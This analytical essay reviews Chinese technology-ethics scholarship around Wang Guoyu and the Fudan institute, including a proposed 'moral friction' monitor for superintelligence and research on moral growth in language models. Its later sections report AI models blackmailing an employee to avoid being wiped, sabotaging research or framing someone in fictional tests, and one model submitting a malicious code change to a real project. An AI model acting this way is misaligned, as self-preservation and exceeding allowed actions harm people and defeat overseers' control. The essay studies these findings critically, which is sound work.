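Wang Guoyu's three levels distinguish ways in which ethics can relate to governance, whereas Wang Shuo distinguishes things that "ethics of science and technology" can refer to. The two schemes can be combined. In a case of research fraud or a dangerous device, one can ask whether the authorities are reacting to a breach, applying a norm or defending the way they govern. But distinguishing these levels does not prevent someone from using "ethics" loosely at all three. Wang Shuo cites the 2023 paper with approval for the idea that ethical problems of technology seldom have a clear answer and need continuing negotiation and justification.

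His complaint about practice is harder to answer. The three levels don't help the hospital find out whether its patients understood the consent form, but a survey would. Wang Guoyu has conceded part of the point. In their review, she and Chen found that empirical work on the ethics of genomics in China "remains scant". Fifty of the studies had "cloning" in their titles, and nobody had conducted a national survey of attitudes to genetic testing.

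However, Wang Shuo asks too much of empirical research when he hopes it can overcome the opposition between facts and values. He cites an analysis of social media after the gene-editing scandal, which found that part of the public thought it more important for China to get ahead than to follow international ethical standards. A ministry ought to know this, but public opinion does not make the experiment right. Explaining why it was wrong requires an argument about what the scientist owed the children.

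Facts and principles can still correct each other. In *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology*, Ma considers ethics review too static for fast-moving technologies and recommends reflective equilibrium, in which reviewers adjust their judgements about cases, their principles and their background theories until these fit together. If a survey found that most patients had misread the hospital's form, reviewers using this method might revise both the form's wording and their idea of what counts as consent.

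### The institute and its work

CAST, the national umbrella body for China's scientific societies, and Fudan University inaugurated the CAST-Fudan Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future on 13 November 2022. The institute traces its origin to the March 2022 opinions and says its core mission is to harmonise technology with human values. It has eight full-time researchers, five postdoctoral fellows, eleven doctoral students and two master's students. They work on the ethics of AI, biomedicine and neurotechnology, and on what the institute calls the digitalisation of ethics.

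The institute publishes a journal, *Technoethics Inquiry*, and plans to set up a digital ethics laboratory. It supports Fudan's professional master's degree in applied ethics, which has recruited three cohorts. It also leads the writing of national textbooks on medical ethics and applied ethics. Its visiting fellows have included Carl Mitcham and Alfred Nordmann, the critic of speculative nanoethics.

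The institute produces much of its work for hospitals and officials. In 2023 it released a handbook on the ethics of AI-assisted medical imaging. The Ministry of Science and Technology has formally accepted the institute's guidelines for AI in medical research and clinical practice. The institute has also published advice in *Reference for Policy Decision* on regulating large language models.

The institute also led the development of Mirror (一鉴), an AI agent that supports ethics reviewers, and has piloted it at Fudan and the university's Zhongshan Hospital. The institute calls Mirror the first such agent in the world and reports strong endorsements from ethics experts. A better test than endorsements would be to give Mirror and experienced reviewers the same applications and count what each missed. Mirror fits most naturally into governing by norms, since software can check whether a consent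 form contains the required items. But people who can be held accountable should decide whether the hospital shares its data at all.

Wang also holds posts outside the institute. According to the institute's profile of its dean, she chairs the national steering committee for master's education in applied ethics and co-chairs the China Computer Federation's committee on professional and academic ethics. In Shanghai, she directs the ethics committee of an international programme on the human phenome, the full set of a person's measurable traits, and chairs the Society for Dialectics of Nature, which brings together philosophers of science and technology.

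### What state backing allows

Few philosophers have such direct access to the people who make rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology receives the institute's guidelines and helps fund its research. The National Health Commission and three other agencies addressed their 2023 measures on medical research to CAST, as well as to ministries and provincial governments. A proposal from Fudan can therefore reach both the officials who draft a rule and the organisations that must apply it.

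The same ties may limit what the institute is willing to say. Fudan University's *Postdoctoral Workstation of the Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future* (2026) gives its aims as building a "discourse system" with Chinese characteristics and making China's voice heard on global issues. A scholar who has to promote a national position may find it awkward to ask whether it is justified. The sociologist Joy Zhang told Lem, in *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'*, that "authoritarian" and "nationalist" tendencies in Beijing had made political leaders less inclined to probe sensitive issues. Official standing is also insecure. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China's ethics guidelines*, the national ethics committee lost its administrative function in 2023 and became an academic expert committee.

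Chinese scholars have nevertheless criticised the authorities in public. *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts how a group of bioethicists, lawyers and scientists condemned He Jiankui in March 2023, when he was advertising a new gene therapy after his release from prison. The group called for more accountable oversight and protested against censorship and secrecy. The Fudan institute has invited Zhang to lecture. The state also funds dissent within the field. Wang Shuo's critique acknowledges a National Social Science Fund grant, and Wang Guoyu's paper on the three levels acknowledges a project of almost the same name.

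It is harder to say whether the institute would oppose something the government wanted. In describing its work, the institute mentions advice that officials accepted or published but no public disagreements with them, though few institutes anywhere would advertise such disagreements. By Wang's standard of justifiable governance, the institute should be free to say when its sponsors govern badly.

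### The 2026 report on superintelligence

Not all of the institute's researchers work from Wang's ideas. In July 2026 the institute and Fudan's centre for global AI governance issued a report on superintelligence, AI that significantly exceeds human beings in key abilities. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence; Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve writers and eleven advisers, and Wang is not among them. Three of the writers, including Yang, are on the institute's staff.

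Yang and colleagues argue that the usual method of identifying, measuring and controlling risks will fail with superintelligence, because living with such systems changes the people who are supposed to control them. They call this "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that human beings take shape within shared spaces, from the bond between mother and child to the nation. Their main example is the suicide of an American man who had become attached to Google's chatbot Gemini. His father is suing the company over the death. They propose "intelligent contract ethics", in which people and AI systems would live by an agreement that they keep revising. An "Ethicist AI" would supervise the agreement and call the parties together when it broke down.

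They describe a mechanism in some detail. For each token *x* (a word or part of a word), software calculates how badly the running model predicts it and how badly a reference model does, and adds up the differences:

F = Σ [loss of running model on *x* − loss of reference model on *x*]

The total, F, stands for moral friction. If F exceeds a set threshold, the system stops and a second program looks for contradictory duties, such as entering a house to save a life and staying out to protect privacy. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The program prevents this by using a four-valued logic, which has a separate value for "both true and false". A small language model then explains the conflict to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, whose ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

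The weak point is F, because it measures how poorly the model predicts a text, not moral conflict. An innocent letter in a rare dialect could set off the alarm, while a fluent request to reject all job applicants over fifty might pass. F is also a running total, so a long conversation could cross a fixed threshold through length alone if the running model does slightly worse than the reference on average. Yang and colleagues aim to catch more than 90 per cent of conflicts but report no experiment.

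Yang and colleagues cite Wang's paper on the three levels only once, in a footnote in their conclusion, and omit it from their 56-item bibliography. They use it to describe governance as deepening step by step, from treating ethical problems, to using ethics as a tool, to seeking governance that is itself ethical. The rest of their paper draws more on Yang's earlier work, including a 2025 report on superintelligence and an article against the view that AI develops continuously. Like Wang, they criticise approaches that reduce ethics to compliance and want people to go on arguing about the rules.

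Yang and colleagues differ from Wang over what an AI system is. In the 2022 paper on general models that Wang co-wrote, Teng and colleagues describe a relation of "human–model (data)–world", in which the model stands between people and the world. Yang and colleagues regard a superintelligence as a new subject that can be party to a contract. They would still blame the developers, deployers and investors behind a harmful system. But they say that when the parties revise the contract, a superintelligence's vote should count the same as that of a person who has refused all AI enhancement. That is hard to reconcile with their promise that human beings will keep the final decision, because anyone able to copy a system could create enough voters to outvote humans.

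## Artificial intelligence: models as mediators and the limits of their moral growth

Wang's paper on general models appeared in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She wrote it with Teng Yan and Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. At the time, most people used such models only through other products. Teng and colleagues reported that more than 320 applications, including the language-learning app Duolingo, had adopted OpenAI's GPT-3 by February 2022. They asked what ethical problems arise when so many products depend on one model.

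### How one model's faults spread

Their answer starts from a property called emergence. A general model's functions arise during training rather than being programmed one by one, and a large increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) can change its behaviour abruptly. Developers may then find unplanned abilities and unforeseen risks.

The other important property is homogeneity. Developers use much the same network design for text, images, video and protein structures, and they adapt a single trained model to many different tasks. A fault that emerged in the original model can therefore appear in every product built on it.

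Researchers at OpenAI demonstrated one such fault by sticking a label reading "iPod" on a green apple, which the company's vision model then identified as an iPod with 99.7 per cent probability. In another test, on 10,000 photographs of faces, a model was more likely to class men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies. Such errors could do more harm in policing, and a firm that adapted either model for that use would inherit them, perhaps without knowing.

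Thousands of ordinary programs may also share one faulty component, but an engineer can usually find and correct the faulty line of code. A neural network has no such line to correct. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that homogeneity also has an advantage, because an improvement to the original model can benefit everything built on it.

### Mediator and mirror

To explain what such a model does to its users' view of the world, the paper turns to Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology. Ihde distinguished four relations between people, technology and the world:

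- **Embodiment**, (human–technology) → world. People perceive through the device, as with glasses, and hardly notice it.
- **Hermeneutic**, human → (technology–world). People read a representation of the world, as with an instrument panel.
- **Alterity**, human → technology–(–world). People deal with the technology as something separate from themselves, as with a robot.
- **Background**, human → (technology/world). The technology runs unnoticed until it fails, as with central heating.

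Teng and colleagues replace "human–technology–world" with "human–model (data)–world". They draw mainly on the first two relations and think general models do badly in both. Glasses work because the wearer sees through them, but nobody can fully follow how a neural network gets from a question to an answer. An instrument panel works because its readings are accurate, but a general model's output depends on the data its developers happened to collect.

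This is why they call the model a mirror of its training data rather than of the world. It learns which words often occur together, so that "bread and" leads to "jam". If most texts that mention a group are hostile, the model reproduces that hostility. Its output also depends on which datasets people chose and how they defined the key concepts. Such a model can perform well on average and still fail people whose needs are unusual. The paper concludes that people must play a larger part in checking what models produce.

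The mirror metaphor explains inherited prejudice well but is hard to reconcile with emergence, because a mirror adds nothing to what it reflects, while by the paper's own account training produces functions nobody put there. The formula is also a better fit for a model that answers questions than for one that sends emails or changes computer code, which acts on the world directly and may do so when nobody is watching.

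### What a toxicity score measures

Developers can try to clean the mirror by removing offensive text from the training data. DeepMind did so with the help of Perspective API, a widely used tool that rates online comments. If 6 of 10 human raters call a comment toxic, it receives this score:

toxicity = raters who object ÷ all raters = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

The score estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. It does not measure how serious the offence is. Suppose that 6 of 10 raters object to a crude joke, while only 2 of 10 recognise a coded threat against a minority. A filter that removes everything above 0.5 deletes the joke and keeps the threat. If the threat is ten times as grave, weighting each score by gravity reverses the order:

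joke: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

threat: 0.2 × 10 = 2.0

Teng and colleagues call for a graded scale based on ethical theory, though they do not propose this particular calculation. They also object that what offends people depends on their experience and culture, so the choice of raters affects the result. They are right that counting objections cannot settle how much each should matter. But a scale of severity would not end the argument, because somebody would have to choose the weights and defend them to people who disagreed.

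The paper ends with three recommendations. Developers should open their data and models to ethical scrutiny, with interdisciplinary committees, transparent rules and third-party review. They should consider ethics at every stage, by training researchers and users as well as correcting data and models. They should also test whether responsible innovation and value-sensitive design can work for general models. Value-sensitive design builds ethical values into a technology from the start.

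Third-party review is the most important of these. OpenAI examined every proposed use of the early GPT-3 and blocked those it thought harmful. Teng and colleagues worry that if only the provider has this power, review becomes less effective and users face more risk. A provider also has a commercial interest in approving its customers' products. But Teng and colleagues do not say who should appoint the outside reviewers or whether those reviewers could stop a release.

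### Does human feedback make models more moral?

Besides cleaning the data, developers can change a model's answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The trained model therefore reflects the raters' preferences as well as its original data.

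Early results were encouraging. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reported three experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which models trained with RLHF could avoid harmful outputs, such as stereotypes, when instructed to. The ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically improved with model size and further RLHF. However, avoiding a stereotype on request is less of an achievement than avoiding it unprompted.

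In *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025), Wang Guoyu, Wang Wei, Cao Yiqin and colleagues define moral growth as the improvement in moral competence between successive language models. Using a "beating experiment" as their basic case, they examined OpenAI's GPT series for basic moral cognition, judgement in moral dilemmas, and moral behaviour. A person may do well in one of these and badly in another. Someone may know that beating a person is wrong but be unsure whether to use force against an attacker, and someone who judges correctly may still act badly.

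They found a significant improvement across the series, which they attribute to learning from experience, supported by human feedback. But *Beyond Verdicts*, a review of 69 papers by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that tests of moral competence rely heavily on whether a model matches human verdicts in carefully chosen cases. A model can match the verdict for a bad reason, or because its training data included similar cases, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show greater moral competence.

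*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives a reason to suspect RLHF in particular. Raters tend to reward answers that mention human rights, universal principles and reducing harm. Models therefore learn to use such language whenever they face a moral dilemma, whether or not the principles guide their other behavior. This language belongs to the two highest of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, so a test based on those stages may overrate the model.

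Later research also suggests that moral growth has been uneven. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Endogeneity in Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Moral Development*, describe AI systems as having a high level of moral cognition but weak and unstable moral judgement. It therefore matters that Wang and her co-authors looked at behaviour separately, since better behaviour would mean more than better answers about right and wrong.

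### Impulse, habit and character

Wang and her co-authors interpret their results through the ideas of John Dewey (1859–1952), the American philosopher and educational reformer. Dewey thought that people develop morally by acting, meeting conflicts and reflecting on the results, and he did not see morality as a finished set of rules.

The study describes this development as a sequence of impulse, habit and character. Impulsive conduct comes from instincts and basic needs. Through life with other people, a child acquires settled ways of acting, many of them customs of the group. *From "Customary Morality" to "Reflective Morality"*, an article on the training of physicians, explains that Dewey thought people must next learn to examine their situation, consider the consequences of their actions and the values at stake, and then choose deliberately.

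A medical student might at first tell patients the truth because the hospital requires it. Later the student may understand why patients need the truth, and so be able to handle cases the hospital's rules do not cover.

Wang and her co-authors conclude that RLHF has improved the GPT models but has not brought them to the stage of character. They suggest that this may be because the models lack self-consciousness, which they regard as a fundamental difference between humans and language models. They infer from this difference that society must also govern AI from outside, through law and regulation.

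The suggestion has some appeal. A guard dog may behave reliably for years, but no one would credit it with moral character, because it cannot ask whether its training was right. Reliable conduct is not enough for character if character includes the ability to examine and change one's own habits.

But Dewey's work does not easily support the claim that a self must come first. *Engaging in moral learning*, a study of Dutch veterans and military chaplains, draws on his view that habits make up the self and that people have no sense of self apart from acting in the world. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described character as the interpenetration of habits. An accountant who is scrupulous at work but cheats at home has a habit of honesty that has not spread to the rest of life. On this account, a model would need its good habits to work together across situations.

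"Self-consciousness" can also mean two things. If it means subjective experience, nobody has a reliable test for it in a machine, so the explanation is very hard to check. If it means the ability to represent one's own conduct and correct it in light of reasons, researchers can test for it, and a model might have it to some degree. Reflection in Dewey's sense clearly requires the ability to correct oneself, but it is much less clear that it requires subjective experience.

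A model can also give good moral advice without being self-conscious. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models reason about morality far better than the average person. His claim is about reasoning, and it is a harder question whether a model acts on its reasoning when the situation changes.

### Do trained values carry over?

The best evidence comes from experiments on Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by doing something wrong. In one, a model acting as a company's email agent learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can blackmail him, accept the decision or object through proper channels. Other tests give models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

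The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The assistant acted the same way in both sets, so the added reasoning accounted for most of the reduction.

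In another set of examples, a user asked for advice about a difficult situation and the assistant replied thoughtfully. The AI itself never faced a dilemma. Training on these examples worked about as well as training on a set of direct examples 28 times as large, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

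These results are evidence against the idea that training can produce only isolated habits. They also suggest a simpler explanation for the limits of RLHF, which is that the training data was too narrow. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its RLHF data on good conduct came from ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models had never properly learned how to behave as agents, and fell back on what they had absorbed from fiction about AI. The raters' preferences were also a poor guide. Choosing training examples with the scoring model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well than selecting cases in which the assistant resisted temptation.

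Still, two of their observations support a modest version of Wang's suggestion. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas a person of settled character would not resort to blackmail because of a change of name. Models trained on documents about the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. Both results show that the models did not consistently apply Claude's values to themselves, though neither shows anything about experience.

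OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less favourable results. Researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before the final stages of its training, and the two kinds of document led to much the same scores on realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic had cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training on documents about the constitution combined with stories of admirable AIs. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that the method does not work everywhere.

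Better moral reasoning does not always bring better conduct, either. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, Endo trained models on 50 moral dilemmas paired with answers at Kohlberg's highest stage. The models' stated reasoning improved in three model families. GPT-4o also behaved better, but Llama-3 did not.

Anthropic's researchers have become more cautious since May. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can therefore learn less about a model's character from what it writes about its motives.

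Claude has also misbehaved outside fictional situations. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute with internet access on and safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and other incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People with full self-consciousness have both failings, so a lack of it is at best part of the explanation.

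On present evidence, Wang and her co-authors were right that models had not developed character, but they had too little reason to treat this limit as fundamental. Training has pushed it back in some cases, and nobody knows how far training can push it. Their case for regulation does not depend on the answer, because unreliable conduct is reason enough to control a system from outside, and societies apply the law to people of good character too.

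### The 2025 lecture on moral enhancement

On 19 December 2025 Wang lectured on "Possible Paths for Moral Enhancement of AI" at a humanities institute of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. Despite the title, the lecture was mainly about using technology to improve human morality. According to the host institute (AI-HSS, 2025), she compared biotechnology, virtual reality and AI as ways to do this.

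Gene editing and nanomedicine might change people's dispositions, but critics object that this infringes free will. Virtual reality could let someone experience a situation from another person's perspective, but it carries a risk of mind control, and the experience may not change how people act afterwards. AI could make a moral decision for the user, give advice, or question the user in a Socratic dialogue. Wang said that AI should help people decide better without replacing or controlling them, and that the final decision must remain theirs.

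The lecture shifts attention from how moral a model can become to what a person can safely use it for, without withdrawing anything in the moral growth study. Her insistence that people make the final decision fits the 2022 paper, which called for people to do more of the checking. It fits less well with the Fudan institute's 2026 report, which would give a superintelligence a vote.

Taking moral advice from something that has not reached the stage of character nevertheless poses a problem. Readers also learn from books on ethics, which have no character, but a model adapts its argument to each reader and speaks as "I". *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, warns that the method makes a model's output look as if it came from a person with beliefs and feelings. Users may then give the advice more weight than it deserves.

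People may also have trouble resisting a model's moral advice. Zhang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment in which Aharoni's team showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. The experimenters worried that people might accept harmful moral guidance uncritically. Someone who always follows a model's advice makes the final decision only formally.

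Of the uses Wang listed, Socratic dialogue best avoids this problem, because the user has to supply the reasons. A model can still steer the conversation through its choice of questions. Researchers could test whether Socratic dialogue helps by giving some people a dialogue and others a ready-made answer, then asking both groups to defend their decisions against a new objection.
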